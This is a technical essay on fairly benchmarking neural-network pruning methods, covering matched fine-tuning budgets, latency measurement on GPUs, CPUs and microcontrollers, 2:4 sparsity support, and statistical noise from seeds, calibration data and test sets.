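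Lin and colleagues' comparison with other published methods doesn't meet this standard. Most of those methods speed up the network while it runs and keep all of its layers, and their success rates come from earlier sources. AutoPruner was the fastest, at 41 milliseconds per request against 58 for the next fastest, but its success rate was 92.6%, compared with more than 98% for most of the others. The table is useful for choosing a fast policy that passes the 90% threshold, but it can't show how much the search contributed.

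Matching the number of training steps isn't enough either. For one robot model, Lin and colleagues trained only small added modules for 10,000 steps with 8 examples per step, or 80,000 examples. For another, they trained most of the network for 150 steps with 64 examples per step, or 9,600 examples. The first run has 67 times as many steps but only about eight times as many examples, and each of its steps updates far fewer weights. A useful account of the budget would list the number of examples, which parts of the network were trained and whether a teacher model ran alongside.

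### A procedure for matching fine-tuning

The following steps are for a developer who compares a pipeline's network with baselines. They assume that all methods start from the same weights.

1. Write down one recipe before the comparison starts, including the optimizer, data augmentation, batch size, teacher and weight averaging. Apply it to every network, including the unpruned one. If the pruned networks learn from a teacher, the unpruned network should learn from the same one, even if that means learning from a copy of itself.
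2. Tune the learning rate separately for each network, with the same list of values and the same number of trials, and choose by accuracy on the development split. A single fixed rate would favor networks with less damage. Repeat the tuning for each training length, because the best rate for 30 epochs may not be the best for 300.
3. Train at several lengths, such as 25, 100 and 300 epochs on ImageNet, and plot accuracy against length for each method. If the lines cross, report where. A method that wins only at 25 epochs may still be the best choice for someone who can't afford more.
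4. For structured pruning, also train the pipeline's architecture from random weights, once with the computation spent after pruning and once with the total. Do the same for a uniformly pruned architecture. These runs separate the value of the architecture from the value of the inherited weights.
5. Report the computation after pruning and the total computation side by side.
6. If a strong rival has its own recipe, cross the two recipes and publish all four results.

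The computation in the fifth step is easy to estimate. Suppose the original network has F₁ MACs and trains for K₁ epochs, and the pruned network has F₂ MACs and trains for K₂ epochs. Then

computation after pruning = K₂ × F₂

total computation = K₁ × F₁ + K₂ × F₂ + search

Dividing the total by F₂ gives the number of epochs for which the small network could be trained from scratch with the same compute. If the parent of AgenticPruner's ResNet-50 trained for the usual 90 epochs with 4.13 billion MACs, a scratch run could last (90 × 4.13 + 200 × 1.77) / 1.77 = 410 epochs, leaving out the compute used by the search. The compute for the 200 epochs of fine-tuning could instead train the unpruned network for about 86 extra epochs (200 × 1.77 / 4.13).

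Two methods that fine-tune for the same number of epochs don't have the same budget if only one uses distillation, because the teacher adds computation. A training step takes roughly as much computation as three forward passes, and the teacher adds one forward pass of its own. For this ResNet-50, the student's step takes about 5.3 billion MACs per image and the teacher adds 4.1 billion, so each epoch takes nearly 80% more computation than it would without a teacher.

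Developers who can't run all six steps should start by fine-tuning the unpruned network with the shared recipe. This takes only one fine-tuning run and a few short learning-rate trials, and it corrects every "change in accuracy" column in the results table. Without this baseline, readers should be wary of a pruned network that beats its original, because that usually means the two were trained differently.

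## Measuring latency on real hardware

Most people compress a network to make it faster, but results tables usually report multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) instead of latency. Esmat and colleagues built AgenticPruner around a MAC target partly because pruning by parameter count leads to "unpredictable inference latency". Their pruned ResNet-50 needs 2.33 times fewer MACs than the original (1.77 billion, down from 4.13 billion), yet it runs only 1.29 times as fast on a GPU. On a CPU it is slower than the original, taking 175.19 milliseconds per batch compared with 96.89.

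Researchers like MAC counts because anyone can compute them without owning the device, and the counts are free of measurement noise. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues warned in *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) that common efficiency measures, such as parameters, FLOPs and speed, can contradict one another, and that a paper reporting only some of them can mislead. For example, reusing the same weights in several layers reduces the number of parameters but not the amount of computation.

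### Why fewer MACs need not mean less time

To run a layer, a processor has to fetch the weights and inputs from memory, do the arithmetic and store the output. Much of this happens at the same time, so the slower part sets the pace. In a simple approximation known as the roofline model, a layer takes at least

max(MACs ÷ MACs per second, bytes moved ÷ bytes per second)

Pruning channels reduces the first term faster than the second. The 64-channel convolutional layer with 56×56 feature maps described earlier needs 116 million MACs, and its input, output and weights together contain about 438,000 numbers. Halving its input and output channels cuts the MACs to a quarter but leaves about 210,000 numbers, roughly half. If memory was already the slower part, the layer runs about twice as fast instead of four times as fast.

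Small devices have a further problem because they have little fast memory. *PruneNAS* (2026), a pruning method for microcontrollers, includes a test on the STM32N6 chip. An unpruned MobileNetV2 ran in 16.01 milliseconds. A naively reduced version with 1.5 times fewer MACs took 96.37 milliseconds because its intermediate results were larger and spilled from internal memory into slower external memory.

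Latency also depends on the number of channels, because processors handle numbers in groups of fixed size. If a group holds 16 numbers, a layer with 40 channels needs as many operations as one with 48. *NIRVANA* (2025), a pruning method for language models, rounds every remaining hidden dimension to a multiple of 8 for this reason. In its tests on an NVIDIA A100 GPU, an older method, LLM-Pruner, made a model slower when it removed 20% of the parameters. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the pruned shapes and the hardware.

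GPUs gain their speed by doing thousands of calculations at once, so small operations leave part of the GPU idle. Pruning often produces such operations, and starting each one takes time. *Path-Conditioned Attention Mobility* (2026) compresses SegFormer, an image-segmentation network, by merging attention layers. Each merged layer kept its own preprocessing, and the many small operations this left limited the speedup until the researchers combined many of them. The same kind of loss may explain why GPUs often gain less from pruning than CPUs. In *Visual Detector Compression via Location-Aware Discriminant Analysis* (2025), pruning cut the FLOPs of the object detector YOLOX-S by 62.1%, a factor of 2.6, but the speedup was only 1.52 times on a CPU and 1.20 times on a GPU.

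Pruning code often multiplies the unwanted channels by zero (a mask) and leaves the layers at their original size, so a speedup calculated from the mask alone is theoretical. *Task-Aware Hybrid QUBO Optimization for Structured Neural Network Pruning* (2026) gives timings for such a network, in which the mask covers 36% of the prunable filters. The GPU time rose from 8.99 to 15.17 milliseconds because the processor did all the original work and also applied the masks. The paper labels these figures as masked-model profiling and claims no acceleration.

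### Which hardware speeds up sparse weights

Unstructured zeros usually bring no speedup on ordinary accelerators, because a dense multiplication takes the same time whether or not a weight is zero. To skip scattered zeros, software must store the position of every remaining weight and look up the matching input. Tasou and colleagues note that the usual storage formats suit moderate sparsity poorly. The zeros in *Small LLMs* brought no speedup on Google's TPU v4 chips, even in a 2:4 pattern.

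NVIDIA's GPUs can exploit the 2:4 pattern because their sparse tensor cores read the kept weights in compressed form. Each kept weight comes with a 2-bit index giving its place in the group of four. The core uses these indices to pick the two matching inputs and skips the other two, so it does half the multiplications and can at most double the speed. NVIDIA has supported this on every GPU generation since Ampere (2020). According to *RT-Lynx* (2026), the 2:4 pattern works with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, while 4-bit numbers need a 4:8 pattern.

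AMD added support for sparse multiplication with its MI300 series. Huang and Liao, two AMD engineers, measured a speedup of about 1.3x over dense 16-bit multiplication (*Unlocking Sparse Acceleration on AMD GPUs with hipSPARSELt*, 2026).

The speedup also depends on the size of the matrices. *SlideSparse* (2026) includes timings of 2:4 multiplication on an A100 with 8-bit numbers and the layer sizes of a small Llama model. As the input dimension M grew from 64 to 8,192, the speedup rose from 1.16 to 2.00. A benchmark on large matrices therefore overstates the benefit for short inputs.

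*Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (Qin, 2026) compares adding 2:4 sparsity to a language model with storing its numbers at lower precision, each of which could in theory double the speed. On three GPUs, layers with 2:4 sparsity and 16-bit values ran at 0.74 to 0.89 times the speed of dense 8-bit layers and had larger errors. They also save less memory, because a 2:4 matrix must store indices that record the positions of its nonzero values. With 16-bit values it takes up 56.25% of the original space, compared with 50% for a dense 8-bit matrix. Quantizing is therefore the better first step, and a paper that compares its 2:4 model only with a dense 16-bit model is using an easy baseline.

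Sparsity becomes useful once a model uses the lowest precision the hardware supports, such as 8-bit numbers on an H100. Qin got the speedups in the table by adding sparsity to dense layers at that precision.

| Hardware and number format | Pattern | Speedup over the same dense format | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100, INT8 | 2:4 | 1.16 to 2.00, depending on size | *SlideSparse* |
| NVIDIA L40S, FP8 | 2:4 | 1.65 | Qin |
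| NVIDIA H100, FP8 | 2:4 | 1.42 | Qin |
| NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000, FP8 | 2:4 | 1.33 | Qin |
| NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000, FP4 | 4:8, in pairs | 1.40 | Qin |
| AMD MI300, FP16 | 2:4 | About 1.3 | Huang and Liao |
| Google TPU v4 (training) | 2:4 or unstructured | 1.0 | *Small LLMs* |

The FP4 row requires a different sparsity pattern. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the 4-bit kernels keep two adjacent pairs of weights in every group of eight, and Qin found that masks without this pairing gave wrong products. Developers therefore can't use these kernels for a model they trained for 2:4 sparsity.

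Software support for 2:4 sparsity has meanwhile shrunk. In 2026, vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, dropped it, as did its companion compression library. The library's documentation, vLLM's *What is LLM Compressor?*, gives "lack of hardware support and user interest" as the reasons. The first reason is surprising because NVIDIA still supports 2:4 sparsity. Version 0.9.0 of cuSPARSELt, its library for 2:4 multiplication, added the recent B300 GPU, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. A speedup from 2:4 sparsity is therefore still possible in late 2026, but a paper that reports one has to name the software and version that produced it.

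In Kodathala and Vunnam's comparison of pruned Qwen3 models, only the 2:4 baseline has a sparsity pattern that NVIDIA's GPUs can accelerate at 16-bit and 8-bit precision. Including latency in the table would show that this baseline and the agent's unstructured model serve different purposes.

### Reading AgenticPruner's latency table

Esmat and colleagues timed their image classifiers on an NVIDIA H200 GPU with 256 images per batch and on an Intel Xeon Platinum 8380 CPU with 8. They used 32-bit numbers, compiled the models with PyTorch's torch.compile and averaged 100 runs. Dividing the original times by those of AgenticPruner's networks gives these speedups:

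| Network | Cut in MACs | GPU speedup | CPU speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.33× | 1.29 | 0.55 |
| ResNet-101 | 1.86× | 1.11 | 3.97 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 1.88× | 1.41 | 1.07 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 2.1× | 1.13 | 1.82 |

The GPU speedups are modest but believable. The measured times include image preprocessing, which takes equally long for both networks and so hides part of the gain. The fastest network on the GPU, a version of DeiT-Tiny pruned by a rival method, took 17.80 milliseconds for a batch of the same size, so preprocessing can't take longer than that. Subtracting 17.80 from both ResNet-50 times (82.97 and 64.35) raises the speedup to 1.40, still far below 2.33.

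The CPU latencies are stranger. ResNet-101 has the same kind of building blocks as ResNet-50 and 1.9 times the MACs. It takes 1.6 times as long on the GPU, but on the CPU the unpruned ResNet-101 took 784.20 milliseconds, about eight times as long as ResNet-50.

Dividing the MACs by the measured time is a quick way to find such outliers, since networks of one family on one processor should have fairly similar ratios. The next table gives this ratio for the convolutional networks, using MACs from the paper's accuracy table and accounting for the batch of eight images.

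| Network | MACs per image | CPU time per batch | MACs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, unpruned | 4.13 billion | 96.89 ms | 341 billion |
| ResNet-50, Isomorphic Pruning | 2.06 billion | 679.97 ms | 24 billion |
| ResNet-50, AgenticPruner | 1.77 billion | 175.19 ms | 81 billion |
| ResNet-101, unpruned | 7.85 billion | 784.20 ms | 80 billion |
| ResNet-101, Isomorphic Pruning | 4.48 billion | 181.09 ms | 198 billion |
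| ResNet-101, AgenticPruner | 4.22 billion | 197.74 ms | 171 billion |
| ConvNeXt-Base, unpruned | 15.39 billion | 363.11 ms | 339 billion |
| ConvNeXt-Base, AgenticPruner | 8.17 billion | 337.82 ms | 193 billion |

The networks' rates, in MACs per second, differ by a factor of 14. Unpruned ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Base both reach about 340 billion, so the 80 billion for unpruned ResNet-101 looks like an error. At ResNet-50's rate, ResNet-101 would have taken about 184 milliseconds, and the speedup of AgenticPruner's version would be 0.93 instead of 3.97. The 679.97 milliseconds for the ResNet-50 from Isomorphic Pruning is just as doubtful, yet Esmat and colleagues cite it as evidence that their own network is nearly four times faster.

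Esmat and colleagues attribute the CPU slowdown of their ResNet-50 to reduced computational intensity. After heavy channel pruning, the network does fewer operations per memory access, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. This effect is real and consistent with the roofline model, but it would lead to a smaller speedup rather than a slowdown. Removing channels shrinks the weights and feature maps, so the pruned network should move less data than the original. Bandwidth alone can't make it 1.8 times slower unless the processor also handles the data less efficiently. Esmat and colleagues mention unfavorable memory access patterns, but pruning ResNet-101 in the same way should then have caused similar trouble. By contrast, *FAIR-Pruner* (2025) reports CPU speedups of 1.34 to 1.41 for pruned ResNet-50 at every batch size in its tests.

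Faulty timing is another possible explanation. The main text mentions warm-up runs for the GPU but not for the CPU, and torch.compile does its slow compilation during the first run. If that run took 60 seconds and was included in the 100-run average, it would add 600 milliseconds to the reported time, which matches the excess for unpruned ResNet-101, but this is only a guess. Another program running on the same machine could have had a similar effect.

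A few experiments would separate these explanations:

- Time every network again in random order, each in a fresh process, and take medians. If unpruned ResNet-101 drops to roughly 184 milliseconds, the original measurement was at fault.
- Read the processor's hardware counters for memory traffic. If bandwidth is the limit, the traffic should be close to the processor's maximum while the pruned ResNet-50 runs.
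- Run both ResNet-50s on a single core, which then has the memory bandwidth to itself. If bandwidth is the limit, the slowdown should shrink or disappear.
- Time a ResNet-50 whose layers are all narrower by the same proportion, with 1.77 billion MACs in total. If that network is fast, the uneven channel counts of the pruned one are the likely cause. Esmat and colleagues typically round channels to multiples of 8, but this Xeon can process 16 numbers of 32 bits at once.

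Parameter counts are also worth checking across tables. In the accuracy table, AgenticPruner's DeiT-Tiny has 3.08 million parameters and Isomorphic Pruning's has 2.90 million. In the latency table, the numbers are reversed, so one of the tables may have its rows swapped.

### Predicting latency during a search

A search for low-latency models needs a latency estimate for every candidate, and timing each one on the device can be slow, so many pipelines, including AutoCompress, use a latency predictor. The simplest kind is a table of timings for common layers, measured once and added up for each candidate. Others fit a model to the measured latencies of networks, or calculate latency from the hardware's specifications. Esmat and colleagues use no predictor and leave device-specific optimization to future work.

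MAC counts predict latency only crudely. If they were accurate, AgenticPruner's four pruned networks would have taken 25% to 47% less time on the GPU than they did. MAC counts can overestimate or underestimate the speedup, even on one chip. On an STM32H7 microcontroller, with three times fewer MACs, a network pruned by *PruneNAS* ran 3.64 times faster, and one pruned by DepGraph, an established structured pruning method, ran 2.40 times faster.

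Predictions from individual layers also tend to overestimate the speedup of the whole system. According to the H100's specifications, adding 2:4 sparsity to 8-bit layers should double their speed. Qin measured a speedup of 1.42 times when timing the linear layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on their own. In vLLM, which runs the complete model, the speedup was 1.27 times for reading prompts and 1.16 times for generating text in batches of 64, because attention and other parts of the model didn't get faster.

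A search makes a latency predictor's errors worse, because it tends to select candidates whose latency the predictor underestimates. Suppose 400 candidates are equally fast and the predictor's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 5%. The candidate with the lowest predicted latency will look about 15% faster than it is. A pipeline's developers should test the predictor on networks that they didn't use to build it, and report both the average percentage error and how well it ranks the networks. The final results table should contain only measured times.

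### Tuning for one device

Pipelines that optimize for latency are often compared with methods tuned for MACs, which gives the pipelines an advantage on the device they were tuned for. *PruneNAS* reached a speedup of 6.42 on the STM32H7 and DepGraph reached 3.83, both with six times fewer MACs. PruneNAS had searched under the chip's memory constraints, while DepGraph pruned only to meet the MAC budget and did so more evenly across layers. The result is useful to someone who needs a network for that chip, but it doesn't show that PruneNAS searches better, because DepGraph wasn't given those constraints.

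A fair control is easy to run here. The developers can use DepGraph to produce networks at different settings, time each one on the chip, and keep the fastest that is accurate enough. DepGraph should get as many measurements on the device as the pipeline does. Comparing only at equal MACs can be unfair to a method that aims at latency, because it may deliberately keep operations that the device handles quickly. Plotting accuracy against measured time, next to the usual plot against MACs, avoids both problems.

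Which network is faster can also depend on the device. The two pruned versions of DeiT-Tiny in AgenticPruner's table have almost the same number of MACs (0.61 and 0.62 billion), but one is faster on the GPU (17.80 milliseconds against 21.52) and the other on the CPU (9.19 against 11.68). Developers who search on one device and report on another might therefore miss the better network, and those who try several devices might pick the one that favors their method. They should name the device they used in the search and decide before the search where they will report results.

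### A measurement protocol

The following steps are for someone who wants to compare the latency of an original network with several pruned ones.

1. Time the file that users would run. Remove pruned channels physically, and measure accuracy, MACs and latency on the same file at the same precision. *PruneNAS* lists accuracies of 32-bit networks next to latencies of 8-bit ones, so its results don't include the accuracy of the networks that ran at those speeds.
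2. Record the exact device, its clock speed and power settings, and the versions of the driver, runtime and compiler. NVIDIA lists an average slowdown of 8.5% on its L4 GPUs in version 0.8.0 of cuSPARSELt and a fix in version 0.8.1. Version 0.8.0 also made some Blackwell kernels up to 18% faster. Differences of this size are as large as the gains that some papers report.
3. Choose batch sizes that match the intended use. A batch of one suits an interactive application, and a large batch suits bulk processing. Report both if the use is unclear.
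4. On a CPU, fix the number of threads and tie them to particular cores. Otherwise the operating system may move them around between runs.
5. Run each network until its times settle, and only then start recording. Report the compilation time separately.
6. On a GPU, wait for the work to finish before reading the clock. A program hands operations to the GPU and continues immediately, so a careless timer measures only the handover.
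7. Alternate between the networks instead of finishing one before starting the next, and time the original again at the end. If its time has changed, something else on the machine has changed too.
8. Report the median and the 95th or 99th percentile. A few slow runs can distort a mean, and users notice slow responses. The 99th percentile of 100 runs depends on the one or two slowest, so it takes thousands of runs to estimate it well.
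9. Time preprocessing separately, and give the total with and without it.

Esmat and colleagues describe their latency measurements more fully than many papers do, giving the devices, batch sizes, precision, compiler and number of runs. In the main text, however, they don't give the number of CPU threads, and they report means without a measure of spread.

### Language models

A language model first reads the whole prompt, a step known as prefill, and then generates its answer one token at a time, which is called decoding. A single latency figure mixes the two. IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), a draft from the organization that develops internet standards, defines time to first token as the time from starting a request to receiving the first output token. Time per output token is the average gap between the tokens that follow. For an answer of n tokens,

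total time = time to first token + (n − 1) × time per output token

The draft also distinguishes latency measured at the user's end, which includes the trip across the network, from latency measured at the server. A pruned model timed at the server would look faster than the original model timed at the user's end, even if the two were equally fast.

Throughput, the number of tokens per second over all users, is a third quantity. Processing many requests together generally raises throughput but makes each user wait longer. A throughput figure is therefore of little use without a limit on the waiting time.

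Pruning can change prefill and decoding speed by different amounts. Prefill speed depends mostly on how fast the hardware does arithmetic, while decoding speed depends on how fast it can read the weights from memory. When Qin served an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 16-bit numbers on an H100, 2:4 sparsity left prefill speed almost unchanged, going from 41,400 to 40,700 tokens per second. Decoding for a single user slowed from 136 to 115 tokens per second, which raises the time per output token from 7.4 to 8.7 milliseconds. With 8-bit numbers, the sparse model was faster at both. A paper could therefore accurately report either a gain or a loss from 2:4 sparsity, depending on which number format it chose.

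MLPerf Inference, an industry benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons, shows how to tie these numbers together. Simulated requests arrive at random times, and the system has to stay within limits on both waiting times for 99% of them. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, MLCommons (2026) lists two sets of limits:

| Scenario | Time to first token | Time per output token | Longest time for a 500-token answer within both limits |
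|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 2 s | 80 ms | 41.9 s |
| Interactive | 1.5 s | 15 ms | 9.0 s |

The interactive scenario allows speculative decoding, in which a small extra module predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them. Participants must use DeepSeek's official module and may not retrain or quantize it. Pruning papers need a similar rule, because if only the pruned model uses speculative decoding, the speedup is weak evidence of pruning's effect. The module may also predict a pruned model's outputs less accurately, since they differ from those it was trained on, so the comparison should include runs with and without speculative decoding.

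MLPerf also checks whether a run is long enough to trust. The log of a version 6.0 run published by AMD records that the run met the minimum duration, the minimum number of queries and an early-stopping rule, and marks the result as valid. NVIDIA's result of 1,175,890 tokens per second for DeepSeek-R1 on 72 of its GPUs is listed with the latency limits of 2,000 and 80 milliseconds and the required accuracy, 99% of the 16-bit model's score. Pruning papers could use the same format, with the unpruned model's score as the reference and the permitted accuracy loss fixed before the search starts.

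## Repeated runs, several model sizes and several quality measures

Pruning and fine-tuning a network again can take days, so most pruning papers report the accuracy of a single run. When Blalock and colleagues plotted published results for the four most common pairings of dataset and architecture, only one method's results included a standard deviation. One method's lead over another may disappear in a second run, at another compression level or under another quality measure.

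### Where the noise comes from

Four things can change a pruned model's score while the method stays the same. The first is the test set. It is a finite sample, so another 50,000 photographs of the same kind would give the same network a slightly different accuracy.

The training seed is the number that initializes a program's random-number generator. It determines the order of the training images, the random crops and flips, and any randomly initialized weights.

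Methods such as Wanda and SparseGPT also depend on a calibration sample, a small set of texts that they run through the model to work out which weights matter. A different sample changes which weights they set to zero.

A language-model agent adds randomness to a pipeline. The model picks each token by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how often it departs from the most probable one. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* ran its agent at a temperature of 0.5 and reports one run for each model. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token, but its output can still vary. Computers round every sum, so a total depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can change with the number of requests a server handles at once. If two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can change which one ranks first, and everything the agent writes afterwards may differ.

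Ordinary training has the same problem. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that results changed with the GPU model and the software version. On one of their five tasks, image segmentation, they never got identical results even with every seed fixed.

### The error from a finite test set

The error from the test set is the easiest to estimate because it requires no extra training. If a model classifies each image correctly with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, the standard error of its accuracy on n images is

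√(p × (1 − p) / n)

For 77% accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the binomial standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 50,000) = 0.0019, or 0.19 points. On 500 items at the same accuracy, it is 1.9 points. Bouthillier and colleagues found that this formula fitted well with the variation they measured by resampling the data on three classification tasks.

If two models' scores have independent errors of 0.19 points each, the difference between the scores has an error of about 0.27 points. This usually overstates the error for models tested on the same images, because they classify many of the same images correctly or incorrectly. Pruned versions of one parent network probably agree even more than unrelated networks. The following table shows an invented case in which model A scores 77.0% and model B 76.6%.

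| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 36,400 images | 2,100 images |
| A wrong | 1,900 images | 9,600 images |

Only the 4,000 images on which the models disagree affect the difference. If b and c are the two counts of disagreement, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

which gives 0.13 points here. The lead of 0.4 points is 1.5 standard errors if the models are treated as independent, but more than three in the paired calculation.

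A paired bootstrap gives the same answer without a formula, and it also works for measures such as macro-F1 that have no simple one:

1. Record both models' answers on every image.
2. Draw 50,000 images at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Calculate A's lead over B on this new set, always keeping the two answers to an image together.
3. Repeat the draw 10,000 times and sort the leads.
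4. Take the 250th and the 9,750th as the ends of a 95% interval.

In the invented example, the interval is about 0.15 to 0.65 points, so the choice of test images alone doesn't explain A's lead. With 500 images and the same proportions, A would win 21 of the disagreements and B 19, and the interval would be roughly −2 to +3 points.

Readers can't calculate the paired error from a published table, because it contains only totals. Developers should therefore release each model's answer to every test item. Without those answers, the unpaired error is a cautious substitute. AgenticPruner's ResNet-50 led the best rival in its table by 0.62 points, which is 2.3 unpaired standard errors. Test-set noise is therefore unlikely to explain the lead, and unequal fine-tuning is a much better explanation.

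### How much the training seed changes accuracy

In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02% with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Longer training with 500 seeds barely reduced the spread.

Picard also fine-tuned pretrained networks on ImageNet, using 50 seeds for each. A standard ResNet-50 averaged 75.48% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points and a range from 75.25% to 75.69%. Two other pretrained networks varied by similar amounts. Picard notes that this probably underestimates the variation, because every run started from the same weights apart from the last layer. Pruned networks usually start fine-tuning from shared weights too, so these results are a reasonable guide for mild pruning. If two methods are each run once and each has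 a standard deviation of 0.10 points across seeds, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.14 points, so a gap of up to 0.3 points could easily come from the seeds.

Strong pruning can make accuracy depend far more on the random seed. Blalock and colleagues pruned a VGG network on CIFAR-10 by the product of weight and gradient, leaving one weight in 16. One seed gave 88% accuracy and another 61%, because the seed determined which images the method used to compute its gradients. Anyone who measures the variation between seeds on the unpruned network, or at mild compression, may therefore greatly underestimate it at the compression level where the method starts to fail.

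Bouthillier and colleagues measured each source of variation separately, changing it 200 times on each of five tasks while holding the others fixed. Resampling the data caused the most variance. The random initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the training data. The published improvements they examined were about as large as the total noise.

### Calibration samples in compressed language models

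More recent papers have tested compression methods with several calibration samples. *OPTIMA* (Mozaffari, Kushnir and colleagues, 2025), which recalculates the surviving weights after another method has chosen which ones to remove, was tested with five. *COMPOT* (2026), which factorizes weight matrices, also has a test with five. *Differentiable Bit-Widths* (2026), which combines pruning with quantization, has results for three samples, and *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* (2026) has results for four. The table gives the standard deviation of average accuracy across samples. The last two rows are calculated from the individual scores.

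| Compressed model | Samples | Standard deviation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 1B, Wanda, 50% sparsity | 5 | 0.05 points | Mozaffari and colleagues |
| The same, with recalculated weights | 5 | 0.18 points | Mozaffari and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 20% compression | 5 | 0.3 points | *COMPOT* |
| LLaMA-2-7B, 1.61 bits per weight | 3 | 0.23 points | *Differentiable Bit-Widths* |
| Llama-2-7B, 2 bits per weight | 4 | 0.16 points | *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* |
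| Mistral-7B, 2 bits per weight | 4 | 1.14 points | *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* |

Most of these deviations are small. Recalculating the weights raised Wanda's average accuracy by 1.39 points, nearly eight times the larger deviation in that experiment. But Mozaffari and colleagues acknowledge that their smallest gains on other models are no larger than the noise.

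The Mistral result shows the risk of using a noise estimate from another model. Three samples gave 44.67%, 44.74% and 44.99%, but the fourth gave 42.53%. Noise also differs between methods. In *ACE* (2025), Wanda's perplexity on LLaMA-7B was 7.76, 7.89 or 8.19 depending on the sample, while the paper's own method stayed between 7.11 and 7.12.

Pairing runs by seed helps as much as pairing results by test image. The 2-bit experiments compared two sources of calibration text, Pile-200 and FragCal, using the same four seeds. On Mistral-7B, FragCal was ahead by 0.48, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04 points. The bad seed lowered both scores by about two points, so it hardly affected the difference. The standard error of the average lead is 0.09 points with pairing and 0.82 without it. On Llama-2-7B, FragCal was behind with all four seeds, by 0.04 to 0.20 points, so running more seeds on one model can't replace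 testing a second.

The 95% interval in *Differentiable Bit-Widths* is ±0.57 points, although the standard deviation is only 0.23, because it is based on three runs, which give a poor estimate of the spread. Five runs with the same standard deviation would halve the interval.

The type of text used to search for removable parts can affect accuracy more than drawing another sample of the same type. *GRASPrune* (2026) reports average accuracies from 59.4% to 62.1% for a pruned LLaMA-2-7B, depending on which of three text collections the search used. Competing methods should therefore use the same collection and samples.

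### Repeating the search as well as the fine-tuning

Developers who repeat their experiments often run the search once and then fine-tune the chosen network several times with different seeds. This saves compute, but a claim about the whole pipeline requires repeating the search too, because a second search might have chosen a better or worse network.

Bouthillier and colleagues analyzed this shortcut for hyperparameter tuning. If k runs share one search, the variance of their average is

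V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρ × V

where V is the variance of a single run and ρ is the average correlation between runs. More runs shrink the first term, but the second approaches ρ × V and stays there.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that randomness in the search gives the final accuracy a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the fine-tuning seed gives it one of 0.1. The total variance V is then 0.26, and the search accounts for a fraction ρ = 0.96 of it. Averaging ten fine-tuning runs after one search still leaves a standard error of 0.50 points, while three complete repeats of the pipeline reduce it to 0.29. A paper based on the single search would report "± 0.1", the spread among its ten fine-tuned networks, which leaves out the variation from the search.

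In these experiments, varying only the initial weights gave poor reliability. Even on the most favorable of the five tasks, many such runs were only about as reliable as two complete repeats. Varying everything except the hyperparameter search was much more reliable, equivalent to between two and 100 complete repeats depending on the task. One hundred of these runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for 100 complete repeats. Someone who can run only one search should at least vary the data split, calibration sample and training seed together.

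*We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) reviewed 85 papers on language processing and found risky uses of seeds in more than half. Bethard considers it risky to fix one seed for replicability or to compare methods by varying only the seed.

An automated pipeline needs complete repeats more than most methods do, because its search is what the developers want to evaluate. Repeating only the fine-tuning would not have revealed the fourfold spread between the agent's three pruning runs on the emotion task in *Scalpel and Brush*. Each repeat should start the agent with an empty history and use a new calibration sample and a new training seed. The baselines should use the same samples and seeds so that the results can be compared in pairs.

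Repeating both the search and the fine-tuning needn't take much more GPU time than repeating the fine-tuning alone. For AgenticPruner's ResNet-50, the search took 21.2 GPU-hours and the final fine-tuning 36.4. One search followed by five fine-tuning runs would take 203 GPU-hours, and five complete runs would take 288.

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend calling method A better only if it would beat B in at least 75% of paired runs, and calculate that a reliable test of this takes 29 pairs. Running 29 pairs would take about 1,670 GPU-hours for AgenticPruner's ResNet-50 alone. Five pairs are a workable minimum. If the methods were equally good, the chance that A would win all five is 1 in 32, or about 3%. With three pairs the chance is 1 in 8, so winning all three is weak evidence. Developers should report every run, since picking the best one introduces selection bias.

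### Why one compression level is not enough

Two methods can swap places as compression increases. In this invented example, method A removes channels from the most redundant layers first, and method B spreads the cuts more evenly:

| Cut in MACs | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 75.8% | 75.2% |
| 2× | 75.0% | 74.6% |
| 3× | 72.0% | 73.1% |
| 4× | 66.5% | 70.9% |

Method A does better until the layers it cuts most have no redundancy left. Results from a twofold cut alone would favor A, while results from a fourfold cut alone would favor B.

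Real methods can also change rank as compression increases. In PruningBench, global ranking beat a uniform pruning ratio at a twofold cut but lost to it at a threefold cut. On the VGG network above, Blalock and colleagues found that ranking weights globally by weight times gradient beat global magnitude pruning below about tenfold compression but did worse above that. They recommend reporting means and standard deviations for at least five compression levels, such as 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times fewer parameters. Most papers in their survey used three or fewer levels for each network, and often just one. A thirty-twofold cut makes sense for removing individual weights, but structured pruning usually needs a narrower range.

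*LLMs can Compress LLMs* reports results at one sparsity for each model. The agent removed weights gradually and the system saved the model before every round, so testing the saved models at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% sparsity would have produced a curve of quality against sparsity without extra pruning.

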